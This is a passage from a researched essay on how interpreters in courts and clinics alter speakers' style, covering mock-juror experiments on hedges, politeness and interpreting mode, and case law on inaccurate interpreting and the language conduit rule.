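Flores and colleagues judged that 63% of the interpreting errors they studied could have had clinical consequences. The share was 53% for hospital interpreters and 77% for ad hoc interpreters, such as nurses and relatives who stepped in. In one error, an interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears.

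A larger study, *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences* (Flores, Abreu and Barone, 2012), compared visits that had professional interpreters, ad hoc interpreters or none. The recordings covered 57 visits to two pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts and contained 1,884 errors, as KFF Health News reported in *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*. That is about 33 errors per visit, nearly the same rate as in 2003, but a smaller share of them, 18%, had potential clinical consequences. The first study was small and the settings differed, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for clinics in general.

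None of the five categories covers style. If an interpreter put a patient's casual description of a pain into formal English without changing the facts, the change would probably not count as an error. A dropped "maybe" could count as an omission, but the total would not distinguish it from a dropped "um". The clinic figures therefore can't show whether medical interpreters change style as often as court interpreters do.

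The word "potential" matters because the researchers judged what an error might lead to, not what the patient or doctor actually did. Similarly, the court recording of the small-house exchange preserves the extra "well", but the jurors may not have noticed it. Hale accepts that recordings alone can't prove that a change affected the listener, which is why Berk-Seligson and Hale also played different versions of testimony to mock jurors. Hale also warns that many smaller studies select examples of bad interpreting without showing how common they were.

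### Why interpreters do it

Recordings don't show why an interpreter changed something, so the explanations are partly guesswork. Memory is one of the better-supported ones. An interpreter working consecutively has to hold a whole answer in mind, and small words can drop out. *Legal Interpreters’ Self perceptions* reports that the linguist Marianne Mason studied missing hesitation markers and found that interpreters dropped most of those at the start of turns longer than nine words. Strain on memory would be expected to have this effect, but an interpreter might also drop an opening "um" because it seemed unimportant.

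In *Approaching the Bench*, Hale (2015) describes an exercise that shows the strain on interpreters. In workshops for Australian judges and magistrates, she shows a rambling 40-word question from a refugee case, takes it off the screen and asks them to repeat it word for word in English. Nobody had managed it when she wrote. Interpreters have an easier task in that they don't have to reproduce the exact words, but they also have to put the question into another language.

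Memory can't be the whole explanation, because interpreters also tidy answers when they have the words in front of them. Hale gave 11 interpreters written questions and answers to translate. They kept more tags and words like "well" than the interpreters in court had, but Angermeyer notes that they still left out many features of powerless speech. They did so even though most had university training and many were Hale's former students, which gave them good reason to know what she was looking for. The group was small and didn't include the interpreters she had recorded.

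The habit may come from the sensible idea that a speaker's stumbles aren't part of the message. People normally leave them out when passing a message on, and another study of interpreted conversations found that interpreters dropped hesitations and hedges to make the result more coherent.

Many interpreters may not realize that a witness's style of speaking is evidence. Berk-Seligson found that interpreters overwhelmingly saw vocabulary as their main linguistic problem and paid little attention to pragmatics, or what people convey by how and when they say something. She thinks interpreters made most of the changes unconsciously, although a biased interpreter could make the same kinds of changes to slant testimony on purpose. In *The interpreter on trial*, Hale (1997) similarly attributes many misinterpretations to a lack of pragmatic competence.

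One interpreter on Berk-Seligson's tapes didn't see why a lawyer would repeat a question. When the lawyer asked "What was his destination?" again, the interpreter replied, "I translated that, sir." The lawyer told the interpreter to try again. Lawyers repeat questions to emphasize a point or to catch a witness in a contradiction, and an interpreter who skips the repetition to save time can undermine either purpose.

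That interpreter was apparently trying to help, and so were others. Brennan's sign language interpreters said they had simplified words because they thought the originals were too hard for deaf witnesses, even though British Sign Language has equivalents for them. Berk-Seligson's interpreters sometimes expanded a question to make sure the witness understood it. The equal-footing principle rules out this kind of help.

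Interpreters also have their own reputations to think about, since listeners may blame them instead of the witness for a vague or broken rendition. Bente Jacobsen, who studied court interpreters in Denmark, suggested that this is one reason they clarify unclear answers and complete unfinished ones. But the pressure can also make a witness sound worse. In one of Jacobsen's examples, the interpreter seems to have realized that the defendant hadn't given the answer the prosecutor wanted, and she added three filled pauses and a "well" to the rendition. *Legal Interpreters’ Self perceptions* reports Jacobsen's view that these additions made the defendant sound less honest.

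Better training could help interpreters with habits and misunderstandings, but it can't supply a word that a language doesn't have. *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting* compares courtroom renditions with translations by experienced conference interpreters and translators, and concludes that time pressure and differences between languages limit how much style anyone can preserve. An assistant that restates the van driver's words in English can reuse "kinda".

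## Which changes alter how a witness is judged

To test whether an interpreter's changes affect how jurors judge a witness, researchers play different versions of the same testimony to mock jurors (people who act as a jury in an experiment) and compare their opinions of the witness. If the versions differ only in wording and are assigned at random, any reliable difference in opinion must come from the wording.

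Witnesses who hedge and hesitate more usually seem less credible, and this effect is the best documented. There is less evidence on the effects of politeness, formality and passive verbs. Jurors can change their opinion of a witness without changing their verdict.

### Powerful and powerless style

The early experiments did not involve interpreters. In the summer of 1974, the anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, more than 150 hours of recordings. Conley, O'Barr and Lind describe in *The Power of Language* (1978) how they found the powerless style on these tapes. They called it powerless because the witnesses who used it most had little social power. These witnesses were mostly poor and uneducated, and women used the style more than men. Besides hedges, hesitations and polite forms, it included a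 rising tone that made statements sound like questions, and many intensifiers, such as "very" and "definitely". Expert witnesses and well-educated professionals used few of these features.

When a lawyer asked how long the wait for an ambulance had been, a powerless answer began, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," while the powerful version was "Twenty minutes."

The researchers presented a woman's testimony from a manslaughter trial as part of a civil suit, so that words like "manslaughter" wouldn't provoke strong reactions. An ambulance had collided with a car, the patient had died soon afterwards, and the witness was a neighbor who was riding along. Actors recorded the testimony in powerful and powerless styles, first with a woman as the witness and then with a man. The facts stayed the same, but the woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, compared with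 2 and 13 on her powerful one, and ran two minutes longer. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one tape and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
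| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Students rated witnesses who used the powerful style higher in every comparison, by 1.35 to 2.80 points. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, and the tenth (how convincing the woman was) narrowly missed significance. The largest gap was in ratings of the woman's intelligence, which the students could judge only from how she talked.

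Conley and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three sets of jury instructions to see if a warning would remove the effect. One was a standard charge, another added that people have different ways of speaking, and the most specific also listed phrases such as "I think that" and cautioned that they might only reflect a witness's usual manner. None of the instructions significantly reduced the effect. Even with the most specific warning, the woman scored 3.86 for convincingness in the powerful style and 0.90 in the powerless one. So if a company warns its staff that an AI has reworded a customer's message, it probably can't rely on them to allow for the rewording.

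### Which parts of the style do the damage

The Durham tapes changed five features at once, so they can't show which ones mattered. Later experiments separated the features. Hosman and Wright (1987), in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*, found that a witness who used few hedges and few hesitations seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Both features also affected how guilty listeners thought someone was.

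Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies*, varied hedges, hesitations and intensifiers independently. Each had its own effect on how authoritative and sociable the speaker seemed, and Hosman found no sign that combining them made any of them worse. The individual effects must have been fairly small, because only messages with few hedges and few hesitations, with or without intensifiers, differed significantly from the fully powerless version, which used all three.

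Intensifiers may not belong in the powerless style. Hosman and Siltanen (2006) compared four types of message in *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms*, and listeners gave the highest ratings to speakers who used intensifiers and the lowest to speakers who hedged. Conley and colleagues had counted intensifiers as a weakness because a speaker who overuses them may not sound serious without them. Both could be right, because one "definitely" adds force but overuse may weaken it, and the woman's powerless tape had 35 intensifiers in nine and a half minutes.

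The effect of a hedge also depends on who is speaking. Wright and Hosman (1983), in *Language Style and Sex Bias in the Courtroom*, found that a witness's sex affected how credible and attractive they seemed when they used hedges or intensifiers. Smith, Siltanen and Hosman (1998), in *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, found that a speaker's expertise changed how hedges affected their authority and how hesitations affected whether listeners changed their minds.

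Almost all of this research used recorded speech, but people mostly read what an assistant writes. Vinson and Johnson compared spoken and written testimony in a simulated student-government case. People reported more hesitations when they read the testimony and more hedges when they heard it. Powerless testimony also led to larger awards when people heard it than when they read it, although the witness's credibility ratings showed no similar difference. An "um" that passes unnoticed in conversation may look much worse on a page, so results from recordings can't be assumed to apply to written notes.

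### One Spanish witness, two English versions

Berk-Seligson adapted the method to interpreting. Her mock jurors heard a witness testify in Spanish and an interpreter put the answers into English. The Spanish was the same for everyone, but the English had two versions that differed in one feature. The same people recorded both versions (a matched-guise design), so listeners couldn't be reacting to a different voice. Jurors rated the witness for convincingness, competence, intelligence and trustworthiness.

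In the hedging experiment, the Spanish witness hedged a lot. One interpretation kept the hedges and the other left them out. Jurors who heard the hedges judged the witness significantly more negatively, so interpreting accurately, as the rules require, put the witness at a disadvantage. Spanish-speaking jurors, however, rated the two versions about the same.

Berk-Seligson suggested that hedging may be more acceptable in Spanish-speaking cultures. Hale's simpler explanation is that these jurors listened to the Spanish and ignored the interpreter. This seems more likely, since the Spanish never changed. If so, we can learn little from the result about how people react when they can understand only the rendition.

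Polite forms had the opposite effect from hedges. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) showed that interpreters can change what jurors think of a witness by changing how polite the witness sounds. Hale reports that witnesses in the experiment scored higher on all four qualities when the interpreter kept their polite forms. Among Spanish speakers, only the scores for competence and intelligence were higher. Hale suspects that these jurors were rating the interpreter rather than the witness, because they could hear when the interpreter left out a "señor".

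This conflicts with the idea that polite forms are part of the powerless style. But the Durham tapes were a poor test of politeness. The powerless versions contained only three or four uses of "sir", and their more than twenty hedges and at least fifty hesitations would have hidden any benefit from it. Berk-Seligson tested politeness on its own, so hers is the better evidence that it helps a witness, at least in an American court. If so, an interpreter who adds "sir" to a bare "no" gives the witness an advantage. Hale points out that translating "señor" as "sir" can have the same effect, because Spanish speakers say "señor" more often than English speakers say "sir", and it conveys less politeness.

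The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures*, drawing on a 1996 article by Gibbons and Grabau, reports two further results. Witnesses were judged more favorably when the interpreter's English was more formal than their Spanish. They generally seemed less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive instead of the active voice. An interpreter might have a good reason to use the passive, such as a Korean sentence that leaves out who did the hitting, but the witness could still be judged less favorably as a result.

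Trying too hard to sound formal can also hurt a witness. In one Durham trial, an assistant ambulance attendant described someone who was only unconscious as "comatose" and used "not cognizant" for events he didn't remember. Conley and colleagues call this hypercorrect speech, and had actors record testimony in that style and in ordinary formal English. The witness's competence score fell from 2.19 in the formal version to −0.09 in the hypercorrect one, and his intelligence score from 0.43 to −1.29. The researchers think jurors work out a witness's social status and then punish him for talking above it.

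Jurors who depend on an interpreter can't compare the rendition with the witness's natural English, which may be why a formal rendition helped. Someone restating a person in the same language is less protected from that comparison. If an assistant changed the van driver's "kinda soft" to "exhibited diminished responsiveness", the mechanic might well react as the students did to "comatose".

### Broken-up answers and interruptions

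A consecutive interpreter may have to stop a witness partway through a long answer. That could matter, because jurors seem to draw conclusions from how long a witness talks without a prompt. In *Social Attributions and Conversation Style in Trial Testimony*, Lind, Conley and colleagues (1978) played the same testimony to 82 undergraduates and 43 law students, either as long answers to a few questions or as short answers to many.

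Long answers raised competence ratings in some cases but not others. Undergraduates rated the male witness 1.58 when he spoke at length and −0.29 when he answered in fragments, but their ratings of the female witness leaned slightly the other way. Law students rated her 2.40 for long answers and 0.18 for fragmented ones. Further analysis suggested that listeners were judging what the lawyer thought of the witness. A lawyer who keeps prompting seems not to trust the witness to tell the story alone. An interpreter who breaks up an answer could create that impression without the lawyer having done anything.

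Berk-Seligson also ran experiments on interpreters who interrupt lawyers or witnesses, or who prod a witness to answer. Gibbons and Grabau concluded from the research on interpreters that a conspicuous interpreter may affect how jurors see the lawyer and the witness, and possibly the court. In the Durham research on monolingual cross-examination, interruptions hurt the lawyer most. When the lawyer and witness talked over each other, mock jurors thought the lawyer had less control, regardless of who prevailed. A lawyer who regularly prevailed scored 0.41 for fairness, compared with 2.00 for one who let the witness prevail, and seemed less intelligent.

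### Polished and faithful renditions

Hale thought powerless features hurt a witness when they accumulate, so she tested them together. She used testimony from four Spanish-speaking witnesses. Spanish speakers rated the original. English speakers heard the court interpreter's actual rendition, a polished version with no powerless features, or a version that copied the original's features as closely as possible.

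The polished version scored significantly higher than every other version on credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four actual interpreters had also raised their witness's ratings above those for the original Spanish, especially on credibility. The fourth, who had added bad grammar and features of powerless speech, had lowered them.

The faithful version got almost the same ratings as the Spanish original. This is the best support in these experiments for requiring interpreters to preserve style. It suggests that interpreters can put witnesses on an equal footing, and that a tidier rendition puts them on a better footing than their own words would. But there were only four witnesses, and Spanish speakers rated the original while English speakers rated the interpreted version. If those groups have different standards, similar scores might hide different reactions. Hale wants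 others to repeat the experiment with larger samples and more languages.

### When a witness hedges, convictions fall

Ratings matter in court mainly if they affect what juries decide. In *Well…ah…*, Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000) measured the verdicts of Hispanic mock jurors who heard a prosecution witness testify in English, or in Spanish with an English interpretation. The witness either hedged and hesitated or spoke fluently. Among jurors who heard interpreted testimony, 47% convicted the defendant when it was fluent and 34% when it was hesitant.

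The defendant had the most to lose from a polished rendition in this case. If the witness had hedged and the interpreter had cleaned up the answers, the witness would have looked better and the defendant would have been more likely to go to prison. An interpreter who tries to help one speaker can harm other people in the case, even if they haven't spoken.

The effect of hesitation also depended on whether a juror's dominant language was Spanish or English. Most jurors were Spanish-dominant or equally comfortable in both languages. They could have understood the witness without the interpreter, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the interpreter's English. Neither the language of the testimony nor jurors' opinions of the interpreter made a difference to verdicts.

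### Accent, mode and the interpreter's presence

An interpreter can affect a witness's credibility even when the rendition is perfect. Hale, Bond and Sutton tested one possible cause, the interpreter's accent, in *Interpreting accent in the courtroom* (2011). They played ten-minute recordings to 224 people from Western Sydney. The English was scripted to keep it accurate, and the interpreters spoke it with either an Australian accent or an Arabic, Mandarin or Spanish one.

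Earlier research found that some foreign accents count against witnesses, but here jurors who heard a foreign accent found the witness more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive. They were also significantly less likely to convict. Sixty-four percent of the jurors were bilingual, and may have preferred an interpreter who sounded like them. Alternatively, jurors may just have disliked the voice of the one interpreter who provided the Australian-accented versions.

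The mode of interpreting has a clearer effect. For *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Hale, Martschuk and colleagues (2017) ran a simulated trial with 447 mock jurors. The accused spoke either English or Spanish, with a consecutive or simultaneous interpreter for the Spanish. Jurors found consecutive interpreting more distracting, but it gave them a more favorable view of the accused's evidence than simultaneous interpreting or testimony in English did. They also found the prosecution less convincing with consecutive interpreting. The verdicts did not differ between conditions.

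In a later experiment, 240 members of the public served as jurors in twelve simulated drug possession trials, held in a real Sydney courtroom with actors as the defendants. Four trials were in English, and the other eight each used a different professional interpreter, four working from Spanish and four from Mandarin. The jurors deliberated in groups, then rated the defendant's poise and communication style.

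The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By the benchmarks they used, 0.22 is small, 0.51 medium and 0.83 large.

| Comparison | Poise | Communication style |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive rated above simultaneous | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Consecutive rated above English | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Simultaneous rated above English | 0.33 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |

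The simultaneous interpreters worked out of sight in a booth, while the consecutive ones were visible to the jury. Jurors who thought well of a visible interpreter tended to think well of the defendant too, with modest correlations of about 0.25, which would account for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for hidden interpreters, 0.16 and 0.17, were not statistically significant but were not much lower, so the booth may have weakened the link without removing it.

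The jurors were poor judges of accuracy. Independent assessors scored the Mandarin interpreters' interpreting at 75% on average and the Spanish interpreters' at 64%. But the jurors doubted the Mandarin interpretations more, apparently because those interpreters spoke weaker English. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for spoken English. The jurors had almost nothing but fluency to judge by. The experiment doesn't show whether the language itself mattered, because the Mandarin-speaking actor was less experienced and tended to overact.

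*Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* reports two studies of how people perceive young witnesses, with 302 English-speaking and 464 Spanish-speaking participants. Each participant heard an interview with a seven-year-old and one with a fourteen-year-old, and half of the participants needed the interpreter to follow the interviews. The translations were verbatim, but people rated the interpreted children as calmer and more comfortable with the interviewer, and a listener could easily mistake the interpreter's composure for the child's.

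Other experiments conflict over whether an interpreter helps or harms a witness. In 1986, Stephan and Stephan found that American students judged Spanish- and Thai-speaking defendants more culpable when they testified through an interpreter. Telling jurors to disregard the interpretation reduced or removed the bias. This was more encouraging than the Durham team's results from warnings about style. In 2011, Shuman, Stokes and Martinez found that people from the Dallas County jury pool awarded more money to an injured man when he used an interpreter. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, which used video testimony about a robbery or a sexual assault, found that interpreting did not alter jurors' perceptions of the defendant, although the interpreter's gender influenced how jurors' existing attitudes affected those perceptions. Differences in the interpreting may explain some of these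 conflicting results, because several of the earlier experiments did not check its accuracy.

### From ratings to verdicts

A better opinion of a witness doesn't guarantee a different verdict. Consecutive interpreting raised the accused's ratings without changing verdicts, while accent changed both ratings and jurors' willingness to convict. In Vinson and Johnson's experiment, the awards changed but the credibility ratings didn't. Parrott et al. varied how knowledgeable an expert witness seemed and found statistically significant effects, but these were of little practical use for predicting mock jurors' decisions.

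A verdict is a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in a witness's credibility should matter mainly in a close case, or when there is little other evidence. Most of these experiments made the witness unusually important. Jurors heard perhaps ten minutes of testimony, often from one person, and gave their opinions without discussing them. A real trial has other witnesses, documents and a long deliberation, any of which could weaken the effect of a few hedges.

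Deliberation may not dilute this effect much. Conley and colleagues cite research showing that jurors' initial opinions are the main predictor of their joint verdict, so a way of speaking that shifts enough of those opinions can change the verdict. The 13-point difference in convictions shows that a way of speaking can change individual decisions, but not how often this happens in real courts.

Dropping hedges also carries a risk that a short recording doesn't capture. JD Supra's *Don't Hedge*, an article on witness preparation, advises witnesses to drop softening phrases they don't mean, but warns that cross-examination can expose a witness who claims more than they know. If an interpreter removes a sincere "I think", the witness might therefore sound more credible at first, but less credible under cross-examination, after failing to defend a certainty they never expressed.

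Outside court, ratings may track outcomes more closely. A mechanic deciding which van to inspect first, or a clerk deciding whether to believe a complaint, doesn't have to convince eleven other people or apply a criminal standard of proof, so their impression of the customer often largely determines the decision. That is a reason to take the ratings seriously, but none of these experiments tested such readers, so they don't measure the harm in these settings.

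### The features ranked

The ranking below orders features first by how well the experiments agree. It then favors features that researchers have tested in interpreted testimony and those that affected decisions as well as ratings. It doesn't rank the size of the effects because the experiments used different scales. A low position means that the evidence is weak, not that the change is harmless. Slang and swearing are near the bottom because the evidence is one mock trial in Japan. Nakamura (2008) concluded from that trial, in *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges*, that interpreters' handling of the crude language had seriously affected the impressions of the people playing lay judges.

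| Rank | Feature | Effect of changing it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hedges and hesitations together | Removing them makes a witness more credible | Several experiments agree, and one found a 13-point difference in convictions |
| 2 | Hedges alone | Removing them helps | Experiments in English and with interpreted Spanish; no difference among Spanish-speaking jurors |
| 3 | Mode of interpreting | Consecutive interpreting improves ratings of the accused | Two large Australian experiments agree on ratings; verdicts did not differ in the 2017 one |
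| 4 | Hesitations alone | Removing them helps | Experiments in English; the effect varies with the speaker's expertise |
| 5 | Polite forms | Keeping or adding them helps | Interpreted testimony; weaker among Spanish-speaking jurors |
| 6 | Formality | Raising it helps, unless the result is stilted | Interpreted testimony for the benefit, English testimony for the harm |
| 7 | Passive verbs | Using them makes a witness seem less intelligent or trustworthy | Interpreted testimony, with little to confirm it |
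| 8 | Length of answers | Breaking them up sometimes harms a witness | One experiment in English, with results that varied by listener and witness |
| 9 | Intensifiers | A few may help, many may not | Experiments in English that point in different directions |
| 10 | Slang and swearing | Altering them changes impressions | One mock trial |
| 11 | Interpreter's accent | Could help or harm | One favorable result, against earlier research on witnesses' own accents |

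## How courts deal with inaccurate interpreting

Jurors can't allow for an interpreter's change to testimony, and an appeal court can't correct it, unless they know about it. Someone has to show the appeal judges what the speaker originally said, what the interpreter said instead and, usually, why the difference mattered. Many court records preserve only the English, so it is often impossible to show what the speaker originally said.

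### How an error comes to light

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Minister for Home Affairs v CAK16* (2019), the transcript of a tribunal hearing contained the English questions and the interpreter's English answers, but nothing that the interpreter and the Bengali-speaking applicant had said to each other. The judge who first reviewed the decision asked the lawyers whether the hearing had been fair, pointing out that the transcript gave only the interpreter's account of the applicant's answers. This is true of any English-only transcript.

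Without the original words, a court has to look for indirect signs that the interpreting was inaccurate. The Ninth Circuit (2004) looks for three kinds of evidence in immigration cases: specific words that the interpreter got wrong, answers that don't fit the questions, and statements by the speaker that they don't understand. Answers that don't fit are ambiguous evidence, because a witness may also give them to avoid a question.

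### Trials the accused could not follow

The leading American case on the right to an interpreter began with a fatal stabbing in Riverhead, New York, in 1966. A jury convicted Rogelio Nieves Negron, a 23-year-old potato packer from Puerto Rico, of murdering a housemate, and he received a sentence of twenty years to life. Negron spoke no English, and his court-appointed lawyer spoke no Spanish.

Judge Kaufman (1970), in *United States ex rel. Negron v. New York*, described how little of the trial Negron could have understood. The prosecution's interpreter translated his testimony into English for the jury but never interpreted English testimony for him as it was given. Twelve of the state's fourteen witnesses testified in English. During two recesses in the four-day trial, she met Negron and his lawyer for ten to twenty minutes and summarized what those witnesses had said.

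An investigator testified that Negron had admitted killing the man over an insult. Negron said the man had pulled a knife and died by accident in the scuffle. Negron couldn't follow the investigator's testimony, so he couldn't tell his lawyer what to challenge.

Kaufman held that summaries, however good, were no substitute for interpreting the evidence as it came in, and that the trial was unfair whether or not Negron was probably guilty. The state argued that he had given up his right to an interpreter by not asking for one. But Negron had testified that he would have liked to know what was happening and didn't know anyone was supposed to tell him. Because nobody can knowingly give up a right they have never heard of, a judge who knows that a defendant has a severe language difficulty must tell them about the right, and the state must pay for the interpreter if necessary.

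Texas judges are now considering how actively a judge must look for signs that a defendant needs an interpreter. According to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Martinez, Erick* (2026), Martinez had an interpreter when he pleaded guilty to robbery but answered the judge in English. At a later hearing he had no interpreter, and when the judge asked him about a legal document he said, "I don't understand it. I don't get it." Martinez argues on appeal that the judge had a duty to find out whether he needed an interpreter.

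Canada's leading case, *R. v. Tran* (1994), also involved summaries. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution guarantees continuity, precision, impartiality, competency and contemporaneousness in interpretation, but not perfection. This means a capable interpreter with no stake in the case should give the accused everything, accurately and as it happens.

Tran was on trial for sexual assault, and his interpreter also testified as a witness. A training text from Interpres recounts that the interpreter reduced this testimony to two one-sentence summaries, one of which mentioned something nobody had said, and left out an exchange with the judge. Chief Justice Lamer thought an interpreter should double as a witness only in very exceptional cases, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tran Case*. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial even though Tran hadn't objected at the first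 one.

The five criteria don't specify who is entitled to interpreting that meets them. In a later Ontario case, the accused, Rybak, argued that they apply whenever someone has any difficulty with the language. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *No Bright Line Rule in Interpretation Cases* (2008) describes the appeal court's decision as a clarification of *Tran*. As its title indicates, the court set no bright-line rule.

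### When bad interpreting looks like lying

Negron and Tran couldn't follow what other people said. In many immigration cases, the problem is instead that an official disbelieves someone whose answers were badly interpreted into English. In *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000), the Ninth Circuit found that an incompetent interpretation had kept an immigrant from presenting relevant evidence and had led the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, to disbelieve him. The court held that this violated his right to a full and fair hearing. The Ninth Circuit (2018) relied on that decision when it granted a new hearing to a man named Aymo, whom an immigration judge had also disbelieved.

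Judge Jones (2000) gives a more detailed example in *Amadou v. Immigration and Naturalization Service*. Mamadou Amadou, who said he was from Mauritania, and his interpreter, who came from Sierra Leone, spoke different dialects of Fulani. When Amadou's lawyer asked what country he was a citizen of, Amadou answered "Senegal" and then, when the interpreter explained the question, "Mauritania". He later said that the interpreter had first asked which country he had traveled from. The immigration judge counted the first answer against him.

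She also decided that he knew too little about Mauritania's ethnic groups. But the hearing tapes contained exchanges in Fulani that the interpreter never put into English. Jones and the other appeal judges thought these exchanges strongly suggested that the interpreter was the one who didn't know the words.

The interpreter repeatedly admitted to having problems, and the immigration judge replied, "Just translate what he said even if it doesn't make sense." That instruction is right when a witness is rambling but useless when the interpreter hasn't understood the witness. The appeal court ordered a new hearing with an interpreter who spoke Amadou's dialect.

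### Scattered errors

Amadou's interpreter struggled throughout the hearing, but in *SZRMQ v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2013), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide how to treat occasional errors in an interview that otherwise worked. A Tamil speaker from Sri Lanka had applied for refugee status, and a reviewer had interviewed him by video link and recommended against granting it. Both sides accepted that the interpreter had made eight errors, twice failing to interpret the reviewer's remarks at all.

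Some earlier Australian decisions had required applicants to show either that bad interpreting had effectively prevented them from giving evidence or that errors had contributed to the findings against them. Chief Justice Allsop thought this too narrow. He asked whether the hearing had been fair, and didn't require applicants to prove that an error had caused the result. When a decision depends on whether an official believed someone, it is often impossible to show what the official would have thought after hearing different words.

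Justice Robertson agreed and distinguished frequent errors from intermittent ones. If an interpreter makes errors throughout, a court can more easily conclude that the whole hearing failed. If the errors are intermittent, the court needs to examine each one as well as their overall effect. Robertson examined all eight, and he and Allsop concluded that they hadn't made the hearing unfair.

Justice Flick dissented. He accepted that nobody could show that the errors had harmed the applicant's case, but thought a reasonably informed bystander would still not consider the hearing fair. There were too many errors, they occurred throughout the interview, and the applicant never heard two of the reviewer's remarks.

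The majority applied their test more strictly than they stated it. Under that test, an applicant doesn't have to prove that an error changed the outcome, but Robertson dismissed some of the errors largely because they hadn't affected the reviewer's written reasoning. If an interpreter makes an applicant seem slightly less honest, the reviewer may never write that impression down.

### The language conduit rule

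Prosecutors often want to use what a suspect told the police through an interpreter. The officer who testifies usually didn't understand the suspect and can only repeat the interpreter's English. In American law this may be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. The Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution also gives defendants the right to cross-examine the witnesses against them.

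Prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own words as evidence, and defendants can't complain that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves. Under the language conduit rule, a court may treat the interpreter's English as the defendant's own statement, so the interpreter doesn't have to testify.

The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in *United States v. Nazemian* (1991). The District Court of the Virgin Islands explained the test's four factors and how later courts have weighed them in *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023).

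| Factor | How courts have weighed it |
|---|---|
| Which side supplied the interpreter | If the government did, this counts slightly in the defendant's favor but isn't decisive |
| Whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead | Vague claims of bias aren't enough, but one court distrusted interpreters who belonged to the investigating team |
| The interpreter's qualifications and skill | Experience can be enough, and simple questions require less skill |
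| Whether the speaker's later actions fit the translation | Other evidence that supports the translated statement also counts |

According to the district court, most courts follow *Nazemian*. The Ninth Circuit (2024) applied the rule when it upheld an agent's testimony about the translated statements of a defendant named Khan. In *USA v. Lucas-Hernandez* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for attempted illegal entry after a border patrol agent translated the defendant's Spanish.

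German Saldana-Sanchez was charged with illegal entry. A border officer had questioned him through an interpreter from a commercial service, who didn't testify. The judge, Ruth Miller, reasoned that the interpreter makes no statement of their own and "simply repeats what he heard the defendant say". She thought questions such as where someone was born left little room for interpreting errors. But the government had given her no information about the interpreter's qualifications, so she left open whether the interpreter's English counted as the defendant's own words.

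Miller is probably right about birthplaces. But "simply repeats" doesn't describe interpreting in general, since even competent interpreters added and dropped hedges in the courtroom recordings. She also noted that there was no sign that the interpreter's Spanish had confused the defendant. That is some evidence that he understood the questions, but very little evidence that the English version of his answers was accurate, since he presumably couldn't follow it.

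The officer and the interpreter had gone over the written statement with Saldana-Sanchez before he signed it. Reading a statement back is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the same interpreter. An interpreter who had misunderstood an answer might translate the mistake accurately back into Spanish, which would give the defendant a chance to object. But an interpreter who had changed "I think so" to "yes" could also change "yes" back to "I think so", and nobody would notice the error.

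### The case for questioning the interpreter

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected this use of the conduit rule. Manoucheka Charles, a Creole speaker from Haiti, arrived at Miami airport with an altered travel document. The only dispute at her trial was whether she knew it was fraudulent, and the only evidence that she knew was a border officer's account of what a telephone interpreter had told him.

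According to the officer, Charles said through the interpreter that she had read the document on the plane and noticed it was "illegal" because it "didn't fit her profile". Judge Barkett (2013) pointed out in *United States v. Charles* that nobody could ask the interpreter which Creole words Charles had used, or whether the word translated as "illegal" could mean something else. If she had said only that the details looked wrong, for example, her statement would have been a much less clear admission of a crime.

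Barkett reasoned that there were two sets of statements, Charles's in Creole and the interpreter's in English, and that the officer could testify only to the English ones. The two sets were not the same, because interpreters transfer concepts rather than swapping words.

Judges who follow *Nazemian* ask whether an interpreter was reliable enough to count as a conduit. Barkett thought the Supreme Court had ruled out that approach to the Confrontation Clause in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), because the clause requires cross-examination even of reliable witnesses. The Court had since applied this rule to laboratory analysts who reported results from machines. Barkett argued that if a defendant can question an analyst who only copied down a number, she must also be able to question an interpreter who had to decide what she meant.

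The other side's best answer is that *Crawford* applies only after a court has identified the speaker and doesn't determine who the speaker is. If the words count as the defendant's own, there is no other witness to confront. Another judge in *Charles*, Stanley Marcus, agreed with the result but thought the court shouldn't have decided such a difficult question in that case. The Supreme Court still hadn't resolved the question when Miller ruled in December 2023.

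I find Barkett's argument more persuasive as an account of interpreting, because a defendant doesn't choose the English words that an officer hears.

 Convenience favors the conduit rule, since the government would otherwise have to produce an interpreter for every routine interview.

Maryland's intermediate appeal court followed *Charles* in the case of Clarence Taylor, a deaf man whom former students had accused of touching them sexually. Detectives questioned him for nearly five hours through sign language interpreters. In the interpreter's English version, Taylor admitted touching particular girls by accident. Taylor testified that he had said only that *if* he had touched anyone, it would have been an accident.

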